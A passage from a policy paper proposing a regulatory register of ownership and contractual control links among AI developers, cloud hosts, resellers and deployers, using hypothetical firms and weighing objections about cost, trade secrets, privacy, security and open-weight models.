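Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) address a similar problem for models that developers use inside their own companies in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They recommend giving summaries to the public and sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. Rosenbacke and colleagues add a useful safeguard that anything withheld from the public summary should have a stated reason and time limit. For a chain of firms, the public could see that Birch can cut off Cedar, while the authority could also see the contract.

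Access to owners' names could depend on the reader's purpose. Since 1 April 2026, the British Virgin Islands has released ownership information to people who can show a valid interest (Mondaq, *Beneficial Ownership Information in the British Virgin Islands Including Legitimate Interest Access*). A cloud company could probably meet such a test for a reseller it was about to supply. A researcher searching thousands of companies for odd patterns would find the test harder to meet.

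An authority checking the filings could adopt the LEI system's grades, which show whether each relationship rests mainly on the firm's own word or whether the issuer has confirmed some or all of it from documents. For contract links, the best evidence would be the agreement itself, a matching report from the other party, and invoices. Cloud companies can't confirm everything, because some sell "confidential" computing, which prevents them from seeing a customer's data. Birch might therefore have no way to tell who writes the instructions that Cedar sends.

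An AI register should publish the number of named links separately from its completion rate, because a register that accepts reasons for not naming a controller could look nearly complete while naming few. *Transforming Data into Opportunities* (Manolova, 2025) reports that 2,892,126 LEI records, 93% of the total, had complete parent information in October 2025. Only 135,451 of them named a parent or head office. The rest counted as complete because the firms had given an accepted reason for naming none. GLEIF's accepted reasons include ownership by individuals, the absence of a parent that consolidates the firm's accounts, and information that isn't public. Many of these firms may have no parent company.

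Penalties will affect compliance as much as the design of the form does. Egan and Heim describe how American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, when regulators did not enforce them. Reports rose sharply after a single $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

### Objections

Small firms have good reason to worry about cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022, though this covers far more than identifying owners. They argue that a high threshold would affect only a few customers, all able to pay. That argument is convincing for companies that train frontier models, but not for the many more businesses that use them.

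A simpler rule would exempt any deployer that uses a model only in its own business and has no rights over anyone else's use. Elmfield would then file nothing, but Cedar would still name it as a customer in its own report. The regulator would not receive the names of Elmfield's founders, but could request them if a problem arose. A deployer whose model made decisions in a sensitive area might still have to file.

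Firms will also object that their contracts contain trade secrets. The record can leave out prices, volumes and technical terms, because none of the six rights depends on them. Sometimes the existence of a contract is itself secret, for example when a developer is about to move to a new cloud. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving some sensitive facts to regulators first and publishing them after a short delay, which would work here too. Publication could still weaken a firm's bargaining position. Cedar's customers might ask for a discount if they learned that Birch can cut Cedar off without notice, but they need that information.

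Owners' privacy is easier to protect. An authority needs birth dates and passport numbers to tell apart people with the same name, but the public doesn't need them. BODS lets a publisher record that a person's identity is known but withheld, and why, which would suit an owner who faces threats. Users' privacy is at less risk because the record describes firms' powers and contains no prompts or answers, and nobody has to read requests to count them.

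The strongest objection is that the record would help attackers. It would list every firm that holds a copy of the weights, and a thief might choose Fern because a small company is likely to have weaker security than Alder or Birch. The public version should therefore leave out who holds weights, and the full version should leave out where the machines are. Some risk would remain, since someone could still steal the full version from the authority. A regulator has to weigh that risk against its need for the list, without which it can't check whether firms like Fern protect their copies.

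Open-weight models pose a different problem because the developer has no customers to report. If Alder had published its weights, its filing would contain little about Elmfield. Birch could still report that it hosts the model, and Cedar that it resells access and writes the instructions, so much of the chain would still be recorded. But a bank that downloaded the weights and ran them on its own computers would have no supplier to report it, so it would appear only if the law required large deployers to file their own reports.
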